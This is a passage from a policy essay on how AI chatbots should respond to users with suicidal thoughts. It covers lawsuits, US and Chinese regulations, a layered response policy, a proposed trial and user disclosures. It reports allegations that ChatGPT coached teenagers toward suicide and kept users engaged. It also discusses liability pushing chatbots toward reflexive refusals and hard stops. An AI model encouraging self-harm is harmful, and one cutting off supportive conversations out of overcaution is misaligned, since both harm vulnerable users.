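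Developers should also consider how many people a policy affects. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) uses a newer count of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users to estimate that over 1.35 million a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new policy led to one extra suicide attempt for every 10,000 of them, that would mean 135 extra attempts among a single week's users, and no individual clinician or user could notice. If every chatbot followed the same rule, users who disliked it would also have no alternative, whereas a patient can try another counsellor. That is a reason to be wary of a detailed industry standard while the evidence is this thin. Scale also lets a company try a change on a small share of users, detect effects that no clinic could, and reverse the change overnight.

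### Lawsuits over continued conversation

Companies also have to think about being sued. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide that April at age 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a dangerous defect even if it was not careless. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents want ChatGPT to automatically end conversations that turn to methods of suicide or self-harm.

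Raine's parents later objected more directly to ChatGPT continuing such conversations. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, alleges that OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm until May 2024, when a new version told it not to "change or quit the conversation". The parents allege that OpenAI made this change to increase engagement. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

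If OpenAI's count is right, more than 100 suggestions to seek help did not prevent his death, so the case offers little support for repeated referral. It is not a fair test of supportive conversation either, because his parents allege that ChatGPT also coached him towards suicide.

*Raine* is now part of a larger group of cases. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes eight. Five of those concern deaths, including those of two minors, and four allege a breach of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. By July the total was about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims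 multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The parents of a 13-year-old are suing Google, alleging that Gemini on her school laptop coached her in planning suicide (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

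No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths, and the coordinated cases could take years.

### Why liability doesn't favour one school

These suits give companies a reason to end conversations early. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that companies facing more liability will refer users to 988 at any mention of distress, cut conversations off or refuse to discuss mental health at all. This is plausible because continuing a conversation carries more legal risk than ending it. If a chatbot encourages someone to die, the family may find the transcript and sue. A transcript that ends with a kind sentence and a phone number is weaker evidence of harm, even if the person was left alone. Lawsuits also don't account for people who stayed alive because a chatbot kept talking to them, since they have no reason to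 sue.

Escalation also carries legal risks. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Any alert that relies on human review, as Trusted Contact does, could prompt similar complaints. Sending an ambulance by mistake or messaging an abusive relative could lead to other complaints.

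A developer therefore can't find a legally safe school. The lawsuits give it strong reasons to prevent replies that encourage suicide or supply methods, which it should do anyway, and to avoid promising more safety than it can deliver. Beyond that, legal exposure is a risk to the company and a poor guide to what helps the user.

### Immediate handover to people

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk and getting people into care. The American Medical Association wants Congress to require every chatbot to identify suicidal thoughts reliably and refer users immediately (*AI chatbots and mental health*).

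NPR reported on a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted the line before she died. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. That is a strong reason to involve someone else, though not necessarily a stranger on a helpline. A chatbot could have asked whether her therapist knew and helped her write a message to the therapist.

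A California bill, AB 1988, would require a much stricter form of handover for companion chatbots. Staff of the state's therapist licensing board recommended supporting the April 2026 version, under which the chatbot would warn the user and refer them to 988 after one "credible crisis expression" (California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026)). After another within 72 hours, the company would have to pause the chatbot. The pause would last until a human moderator had reviewed the messages in context and decided what to do, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

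A moderator may notice that the user is writing a novel, or is doing far worse tonight than last week. But until the moderator finishes, the review is in effect a hard stop. Applying the rule to general assistants would also take many moderators. If each of ChatGPT's 1.35 million users with explicit signs needed one ten-minute review a week, the reviews would take 225,000 hours a week, or 7,500 people working 30 hours each. A rich company could pay for that, but it would compete for staff with helplines, most of which are already short of them.

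Handover is easier to defend when it is a warm handoff that the user can decline. Participants in the workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz prepared for called the warm handoff a largely unsolved design problem, but thought shared standards could come quickly.

### The chatbot as a community helper

Teachers, religious leaders and friends often hear about suicidal thoughts before any clinician does. Courses such as Question, Persuade, Refer train these people, often called gatekeepers, to respond. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to work the same way. The chatbot would ask about risk, stay supportive during a referral, and look for realistic next steps, such as a local peer group or help with housing. If the user was willing, it could also help write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line.

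The proposal borrows from all three schools. It avoids the cold referral without presenting the chatbot as a therapist. It also suits people like the woman in NPR's story, who had people she could tell but hadn't told them. Kaveladze and colleagues also want the chatbot to admit that trained humans are more reliable.

Their article proposes these rules but reports no test of a chatbot that follows them. Microsoft Research supported the work, and 7 of the 14 authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of the writing. Two others work for LivingWorks, which sells suicide prevention training. An AI company would benefit from the proposed legal protection, and a training company would benefit if its model spread. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason to check how well gatekeeper training works.

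A 2009 review by Isaac and colleagues, which the article cites without giving its results, found that training improves helpers' knowledge, skills and attitudes. Some large programmes for soldiers and doctors had also reported fewer suicides, but the reviewers called for randomised trials. In 2015 Danuta Wasserman and colleagues published one, with 11,110 pupils at 168 European schools. Training school staff in Question, Persuade, Refer did not significantly reduce pupils' suicide attempts over a year, while a programme taught directly to pupils roughly halved attempts.

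A chatbot may also lack what makes a gatekeeper useful. Training gives a teacher knowledge and confidence, but the teacher also knows the pupil already, notices when they are absent and can walk with them to the counsellor's office. A language model has plenty of knowledge but lacks these other advantages. The community-helper model is still a sensible guide to how a chatbot should make a referral, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for safety planning.

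### A layered policy

A developer could combine the schools by making each response harder to trigger as the cost of a mistake rises.

| Layer | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and planning | The user mentions suicidal thoughts | The chatbot asks directly, listens to the story and offers to turn it into a plan |
| Referral | From the start | A local helpline stays visible; the chatbot asks once what might get in the way, and offers again if the danger seems to grow |
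| Chosen contact | Danger looks serious, and the user agreed to alerts in advance | The chatbot encourages the user to make contact first; a trained reviewer decides whether to send an alert |
| Emergency services | The user has begun an attempt, or is clearly about to and refuses every step to stay safe | The chatbot urges the user to call; the company acts only if it has told users that it might and has people able to do it properly |

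Planning by default means only that the person should come away from an hour of conversation with something they can use the next time they are in crisis, even if it is just a warning sign and one friend's name.

This policy's main attraction is that conversation, planning and referral need very little prediction. The chatbot can offer a conversation and a crisis line number to everyone who mentions suicide, so it doesn't have to work out which few are at greatest risk. Prediction matters only in the lower half of the table, where a plain statement from the user is more informative than a risk score.

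The objections are serious, though. The evidence for the parts comes from human helpers, and nobody has tested the combination. A planning conversation also takes many messages, and chatbots' safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, so the developer would have to test how the chatbot behaves at the fiftieth message as well as the first. Supporters of the referral school will also object that a user who spends an hour on a plan with the chatbot could have spent that hour with a counsellor. Keeping the helpline visible throughout only partly answers this objection.

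Supporters of non-coercion will object to the last layer, because even a rare exception can frighten someone who has been through a forced hospital stay. Their practical case is strong for now, because a company without trained dispatch staff or arrangements with local emergency services can't provide this layer responsibly. Such a company should leave the layer out and say so. That means accepting that some people will refuse all help and die, which is terrible, but sending police to an address guessed from billing details might save few of them.

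With those limits, the layered policy is the best provisional choice for a capable general assistant. It uses the approach with the most evidence, keeps the referral, which takes little effort, and relies least on the judgement that nobody makes well.

### Preferences set in advance

A settings page might let adults decide some of these rules for themselves, including whether the chatbot shows a helpline every time or only once, whom the company may alert, whether it may ever call emergency services, and whether the chatbot should remember a safety plan. Someone like Helen could turn off the repeated helpline message, and someone who knows they go silent in a crisis could ask for more intervention than the default.

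As with Trusted Contact, a person who wants nobody to interfere tonight can simply change the settings. A developer could apply requests for more help at once but delay removing a contact for, say, 48 hours. During the delay, however, the company might alert someone the user no longer wants involved, which strict supporters of non-coercion would reject. A possible compromise is to let users decide, when they set up the contact, whether to delay removal.

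Few people are likely to fill in the page before their first crisis, because few expect to need it, so the default will still apply to most conversations. The chatbot could offer the choices a day or two after a crisis conversation, when the person is calmer and knows what did and didn't help. Developers should also consider that an abusive partner with access to the phone could read the settings or name themselves as the contact. Whatever settings a person chooses, the chatbot should keep paying attention to what they say. If someone who has turned off helpline numbers says they have begun an attempt, the chatbot should not ignore it.

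### A safe harbour

If companies end conversations because they fear lawsuits, legislators could reduce that fear. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would protect a developer from liability if it could show that its product followed agreed guidelines for crisis support. ALEC's *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, a model text for state legislators, also includes a voluntary safe harbour. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* goes further, proposing that policymakers consider shields like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

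A shield like Section 230 could protect a careless company as well as a careful one, whereas a safe harbour would require the company to follow guidelines. But the field hasn't agreed on any guidelines, so legislators who wrote them today would have to choose a school. If they required only an immediate referral, every company would have a legal reason to adopt the hard stop and less reason to find out whether it works.

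Families of people who have died would also lose a way to get answers and compensation. The Raines' lawsuit made some details of OpenAI's alleged changes to its guidelines widely known.

A narrower safe harbour is easier to support. It could protect a company from liability for continuing a supportive conversation, but not for a reply that encouraged suicide or gave dangerous information. In return, the company would have to publish what happened to users who agreed to follow-up and let outsiders audit its system. The protection could lapse after three years unless the results justified renewing it.

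### Where the choice should differ

**Minors.** A 15-year-old shouldn't be able to turn off all outside help in a settings page, and the threshold for involving an adult should be lower than for a 40-year-old. The adult need not be a parent if the developer can arrange an alternative, such as a children's helpline. Some harm may also begin before a teenager mentions suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) and another firm sued OpenAI on behalf of a 15-year-old who had died. They allege that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If so, a policy that applied only once he mentioned suicide would have come too late.

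Stricter rules can also do harm, as Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues in its title. One way this could happen is that a teenager shut out of a careful assistant moves to a careless one.

**Companion apps.** A user may have spent months talking to a character who acts as a friend. Kaveladze and colleagues give the example of a "zany alien friend" who suddenly turns into an authoritative helper, which would be jarring, but staying in character could be just as inappropriate. It is probably better for the app to drop the character, briefly explain why, and continue in a plain voice. An app that has failed tests as badly as those in Liao's study should not attempt a safety plan. Until its developer has fixed it, a short, kind message with a helpline is safer, although suddenly ending the conversation may hurt more coming from a "friend"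 than from a search tool.

**Countries without helplines.** According to Saltz and Leibowicz, 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, yet their primer focuses on English and the United States. Where no helpline exists, or it doesn't answer at night, a policy based on referral offers little. The chatbot can still help someone make a safety plan and ask which relative, nurse or religious leader they trust. It must not give them an American number, and the developer needs to check regularly that local numbers work. In countries where attempting suicide is a crime, calling the police could lead to a prosecution, so the developer should limit the emergency layer to medical help or leave it out.

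### A trial that could compare policies

If the plaintiffs' account is right, in May 2024 OpenAI replaced its rule of refusing with a rule of staying in the conversation, and applied the new rule to all users. If it had kept the old rule for a randomly chosen half of its users for a few months and followed up with both groups, it might now know which rule was safer. Companies will keep changing these policies, and they could learn more from the next change by running a trial like this.

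Every adult in the trial would get the same minimum. The chatbot would ask directly about suicide, keep a local helpline visible, refuse dangerous information, and urge anyone who had begun an attempt to call for an ambulance. Beyond that, chance would decide which of three policies a person got:

- The chatbot concentrates on getting the user to another person, and helps them make contact.
- It listens to the story of the crisis and works towards a safety plan.
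- It listens for as long as the user wants, and discusses outside help only if the user is open to it.

The researchers shouldn't introduce a bare hard stop anywhere. They could test one in a product that already uses it by giving half the users a conversation as well. No user would then get less help than they would have without the trial.

People can't give careful consent in the middle of a crisis, so the company would have to invite them beforehand, perhaps through a notice to all adult users. Volunteers would agree to random assignment, follow-up questions and, if they wished, a link to their health and death records. They will differ from other users, though. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* raises a similar problem with training data, which may leave out people who withhold or withdraw consent. The company could instead assign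 whole regions to a policy without asking anyone, as companies often do with ordinary features. The sample would then be more representative, but an ethics committee would rightly want a very good reason for skipping consent.

The main outcome should be suicide attempts over six months. Researchers should also ask whether people contacted anyone, used a plan, felt coerced and would tell a chatbot the truth again. Suppose 3% of participants would attempt suicide under one policy and 2.4% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need complete data on about 11,500 people per policy. If only half answered the follow-up, it would need to enrol 23,000 per policy, or 69,000 across three policies. No clinic could enrol that many, but it is about 5% of the ChatGPT users who show explicit signs in one week. The link to records matters because people who died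 or got much worse would be among those who didn't answer.

An independent board would review the results as they came in and stop the trial if one policy was clearly doing harm. The company shouldn't hold the data alone. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop wanted a trusted third party to keep sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers, and one would be useful for this trial.

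Researchers could test alerts to a chosen contact by inviting a random half of participants to name one, while still letting the others do so. They would then compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, because people with a close friend to name are probably safer already. An ethics committee probably wouldn't let a company randomly choose who gets a police visit without consent, so to study those visits, researchers would have to wait for an administrative accident like the one in Allegheny County. A company would also have to start reporting users to the police before anyone could study the effects.

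## What developers should disclose

Users can benefit from a policy only if they know about it. Daniel can't nominate his brother if he doesn't know the feature exists, and Victor will probably hide how bad things are until he knows whom the company might tell. A developer can tell users what the assistant will try to do, what it will refuse, who may read the conversation or hear about it, and what evidence supports the policy.

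### Before a crisis and during one

Someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to read a policy page, so most of this has to come earlier.

| What the user learns | Before a crisis | During a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant will try to do | Helps people choose between products | A sentence at most |
| What it will refuse | Matters mainly if it may end or pause the conversation | When it refuses, with the reason |
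| Who may read or hear about the conversation | Essential | Essential, and before anyone outside gets involved |
| What evidence supports the policy | Helps people decide how far to rely on the chatbot | Only if they ask |

The third row matters most because it affects what people decide to say. If Owen learns only after describing his plans that a reviewer may read his answer, he has lost the chance to decide whether to share them. But a warning just before the question might make him stop typing. He could have taken in the same information calmly when he opened his account a month earlier.

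Developers should also tell users in advance if a chatbot may pause or stop replying, so that someone who relies on it at night can arrange something else.

A developer doesn't have to publish the exact phrases its detector reacts to, because the list would mostly help people get around the safeguards on dangerous information. The developer can still describe the kind of situation that leads to an alert.

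### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's main law on the subject, covers companion chatbots, which it defines to include any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some other narrow products, but not general assistants as a group, so a company like OpenAI can't safely assume it is exempt.

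An operator (the company that makes the chatbot available) must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation, and its protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, that phrase would stop a chatbot from discussing a user's suicidal thoughts at all. The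 legislature probably meant harmful content, since the law elsewhere requires a response, but a cautious company lawyer could cite the phrase to justify a hard stop.

The number of referrals will be a poor measure of whether users are safer. It rises if more people are in danger, if the detector raises more false alarms, or if the chatbot repeats a referral. Claude's banner, for instance, can reappear after about two hours, so one person who talks for eight hours might account for four referrals. The law also allows the report to include "only" the listed information, so a company that knows how many users reached a helpline would have to publish that number elsewhere.

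New York's law is shorter. Its section on suicide makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring the user to a crisis service, but doesn't require the company to publish that protocol (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The law took effect in November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

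Another section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), requires a notice that the user "is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The notice is accurate, but a user could easily take it to mean that no human will see the conversation. If staff may review it, the company should say so alongside the notice.

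Other states have followed, and *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 with such laws by June 2026. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are the broadest, covering any publicly available AI service that primarily simulates human conversation. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that every enacted law it compared requires a protocol for referring people to crisis resources.

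Washington's law allows "automated or human-mediated responses" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026), so a company doesn't have to involve a person. The company must publish the protocol on its website and on any platform where the chatbot is available, along with information about the previous year's referrals. Oregon's legislature considered a similar yearly report. According to the Oregon Legislative Assembly, an amended version of the bill would have required companies to post the report on a public website instead of sending it to the state health authority.

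In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services that called for a person to take over when a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm, and for the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't specifically require a suicide protocol.

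### Alerts to parents under Adam's Law

California has stricter rules for children. The governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, in September 2026, and its main duties begin in July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- Notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child at risk of serious harm. The company must tell the child that it is doing so.
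- Give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or an equivalent helpline.

A company can therefore comply without telling a parent. *A Victory for Children*, the California Senate's press release on the bill, refers to "provisions requiring notice to a parent", which could give families the wrong impression. An earlier version of the bill did require notice to a linked parent within 12 hours when a child was at substantial risk, according to the California Legislature. The company should tell parents who link an account which of the two options it has chosen.

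The law also requires companies to tell children with linked accounts, in language suited to their age, that a parent may be notified. The required warning covers anything that indicates "potential risks" to the child's safety or well-being, which is much broader than a credible and imminent threat. If a company copies that wording, Maya might think it will notify her mother if she admits to a passing suicidal thought. The company would do better to describe its real threshold for notifying a parent.

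An honest notice to a teenager should include two other provisions. Once a company has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. If the child has self-harmed, the company must also notify a parent if practicable, unless it already has. Parents can still request their child's personal information under existing privacy law, so a company shouldn't promise Maya that her mother will never see what she wrote.

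None of the suicide provisions above expressly requires a company to tell adult users who may read their conversations. Those provisions mostly concern referrals, though privacy law may cover some of this disclosure.

### Two published protocols

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for its chatbot Pi, covers largely the same topics as Anthropic's protocol for Claude. Both companies use ThroughLine's directory of helplines, and Inflection AI says it wrote its protocol to comply with the California law.

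| | Claude | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| What it will try to do | Respond with empathy, encourage human support and stay supportive | Acknowledge distress, encourage the user to seek support and refer them |
| What it will refuse or stop | Content that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm | Conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm; it may also pause the chat |
| Who may read or hear about the conversation | Not stated | Not stated |
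| Evidence | No study cited; a link to the company's own tests | "Custom safety benchmarks", without results |
| School | None named | None named |

The most important difference is that Inflection AI says Pi may "temporarily pause the conversation so the user takes a break", while Anthropic wants Claude to remain supportive. Pi's pause is a short hard stop, but the protocol doesn't specify what triggers it, how long it lasts or whether the helpline stays on the screen. A user who wants company through the night would have good reason to prefer Claude's policy, but would have to compare the two documents to discover the difference.

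Anthropic's protocol uses the term "evidence-based" five times without citing a study. The results that companies publish mostly measure how well a chatbot follows its developer's rules. OpenAI, for example, estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced by 65% the rate of replies that didn't fully comply with its standards for difficult mental health conversations. That figure is useful, but it doesn't measure whether any user was safer afterwards. Anthropic would be more candid if it stated that safety planning has good evidence when a human helps, and that nobody has tested whether it works as well with a chatbot.

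Anthropic's protocol also leaves out Koko's safety plan tool, which appears only on a separate help page. According to that page, using the crisis resources doesn't affect a person's account, and Anthropic doesn't send conversations to helplines. The page doesn't explain when Anthropic's own staff might read them. Anthropic (2025) mentions in its transparency hub that authorities can make emergency requests for user data. Someone who wants to know whether the police could see what they wrote would have to check several pages and would still have only an incomplete answer.

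OpenAI is more specific about alerts. Its *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample of the message that the contact would receive, and promises that if a user sees no notice about a possible alert, "the conversation will not be sent for human review". Users need plain statements like this, but it appears in a description of one feature. A reader could take it to cover every kind of human review, including checks for threats to other people, so OpenAI should say whether it does.

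OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says confidentiality may have exceptions in the "rare case" of immediate, clear danger, and that the listener will try to work with the person before involving emergency services. Anthropic's page describes the exception in much the same way. Neither page states plainly that some helplines may send police or an ambulance without consent. The exception is rare overall but, in Drapeau's figures, far more common for callers at imminent risk.

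### Whether disclosure silences people

The main argument against saying all this is that it may frighten people into silence. In the best-known test, a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 teenagers at Californian high schools listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. Depending on the version, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

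| What the doctor promised | Teenagers willing to return to the doctor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

The teenagers were also more willing to discuss sensitive subjects, including mental health, when the doctor gave either promise (46.5%) than when the doctor gave none (39%).

About one teenager in ten would have returned if promised complete confidentiality but not if told the exceptions. But a company that may alert a parent can't honestly make that promise. It can either explain the exceptions or keep quiet, and explaining them did no worse than keeping quiet in Ford's trial. It may have done better, although a simple calculation suggests the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

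The teenagers in the trial were only imagining an appointment, and Ford's team did not select them for being suicidal. Teenagers may also already suspect that doctors talk to parents, so even a limited promise of confidentiality is reassuring. Someone who thinks a chatbot is completely private could find the same statement alarming, so the trial may underestimate how many chatbot users would fall silent.

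There is even less evidence from helplines. The Koko trial included a reply about how rarely helplines send help without consent, but the app also answered other objections, so the effect of that reply alone is unknown. No published trial appears to have compared a helpline that explains its rescue policy with one that doesn't.

A developer has to weigh the risk of silence against the harm of an unexpected alert. Suppose Victor believes the conversation is private, describes his worst night, and then gets a call from a worried relative. The alert might save his life. It might also convince him never to confide in a chatbot, a friend or a doctor again, as his nine days on a locked ward nearly did. He may also warn other people, who will then learn about the policy from him instead of the company.

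Some health organisations worry about automatic escalation for similar reasons. The Policy Center for Maternal Mental Health thinks that automatically referring suicidal mothers to an emergency room or child protection services can do more harm than good, and its *Suicide Screening Protocol* (2025) aims to prevent maternity clinics from doing so. This is an opinion, not a trial result, but a new mother would understandably want to know beforehand if an honest answer could lead to a visit from child protection services.

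On balance, developers should disclose the limits of confidentiality. There is only modest evidence that disclosure discourages people from talking about suicide, and secrecy works only until the first alert. Precise disclosure can also reduce fear, because many people expect intervention for thoughts that would never trigger it, as Blanchard and Farber's therapy clients did. Developers could publish how many people mentioned suicide in the past year and how many of those conversations led to an alert. They should give a separate figure for people who said they were about to act, because an average over everyone would falsely reassure that group.

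### A safeguard that users can't find

Users may never see a policy that a developer has published. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked how people learn about Trusted Contact, which alerts someone the user has nominated. Chatterjee had never received notice of it, and neither had an editor or several other users. A producer, Megan Lim, then opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature during setup.

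When Lim asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first couldn't identify the feature and suggested she was thinking of another app. It described the feature correctly after Chatterjee insisted it existed. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

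This was an informal check by a handful of people, and part of it used voice, where the feature was unavailable. Still, new users who can't find a safeguard at sign-up are unlikely to have it in place when a crisis comes. Suggesting it during a crisis is better than nothing, but the contact then has to accept an invitation, which may take days. Holly Wilcox told NPR that offering the feature to all users before any emergency would be ideal.

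The setup seems less of a problem. Ursula Whiteside tried it and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues ran earlier in the year, people with experience of suicidal thoughts had asked for something like it. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone, since many believe they are a burden. She also pointed out that a trained clinician can help a patient decide whom to choose, which a settings page doesn't do.

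Adam's Law addresses this problem for children. It requires companies to test, by January 2028 and every two years after that, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Developers could run the same test with adults. They might ask a hundred new users to find out who would be told if a user mentioned suicide, and count how many get the right answer within two minutes.

### A model notice

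The notice below, which is under 120 words, is for a general assistant that follows the layered policy without the emergency layer. The developer would show it when an adult opens an account and keep it in the settings. During a crisis, the assistant would repeat only the parts that apply.

| Notice | Reason for the line |
|---|---|
| This chatbot is an AI. If you mention suicide, it will ask about it, listen, and help you plan how to stay safe. | Direct questions feel less like an interrogation if people expect them. |
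| It won't give information that could help you hurt yourself, but it will keep talking. | A refusal can feel like a rejection, so the promise to continue matters as much as the limit. |
| If you've chosen a contact and seem in serious danger, trained staff may read the chat. You'll see a notice first. | This answers the question most likely to affect what people say. If staff also read chats for other reasons, the line has to include them. |
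| They may ask your contact to check on you, without sharing what you wrote. | People may be more willing to name a brother or friend who won't see the details. |
| We don't send emergency services. If you need them, call [local number]. | Victor learns that the company won't send anyone, and Owen learns that he can't count on it to. |
| [Local helpline] is free. It may send help without your consent if your life is in danger. | People should know this before they call. Helplines differ, so the developer needs to store each one's rule with its number. |
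| Nobody yet knows whether talking to a chatbot prevents suicide. | This discourages people from relying on the chatbot alone. It comes last, and the assistant shouldn't volunteer it to someone in despair. |

A 15-year-old needs a different version. If the company alerts linked parents, the lines about a chosen contact could become: "If we think you may be about to seriously hurt yourself, we may tell the parent linked to your account. We'll tell you when we do. If telling them could put you in danger, say so." The last sentence lets Maya explain why her mother is the wrong person to call, and gives the company information it needs to follow the law.
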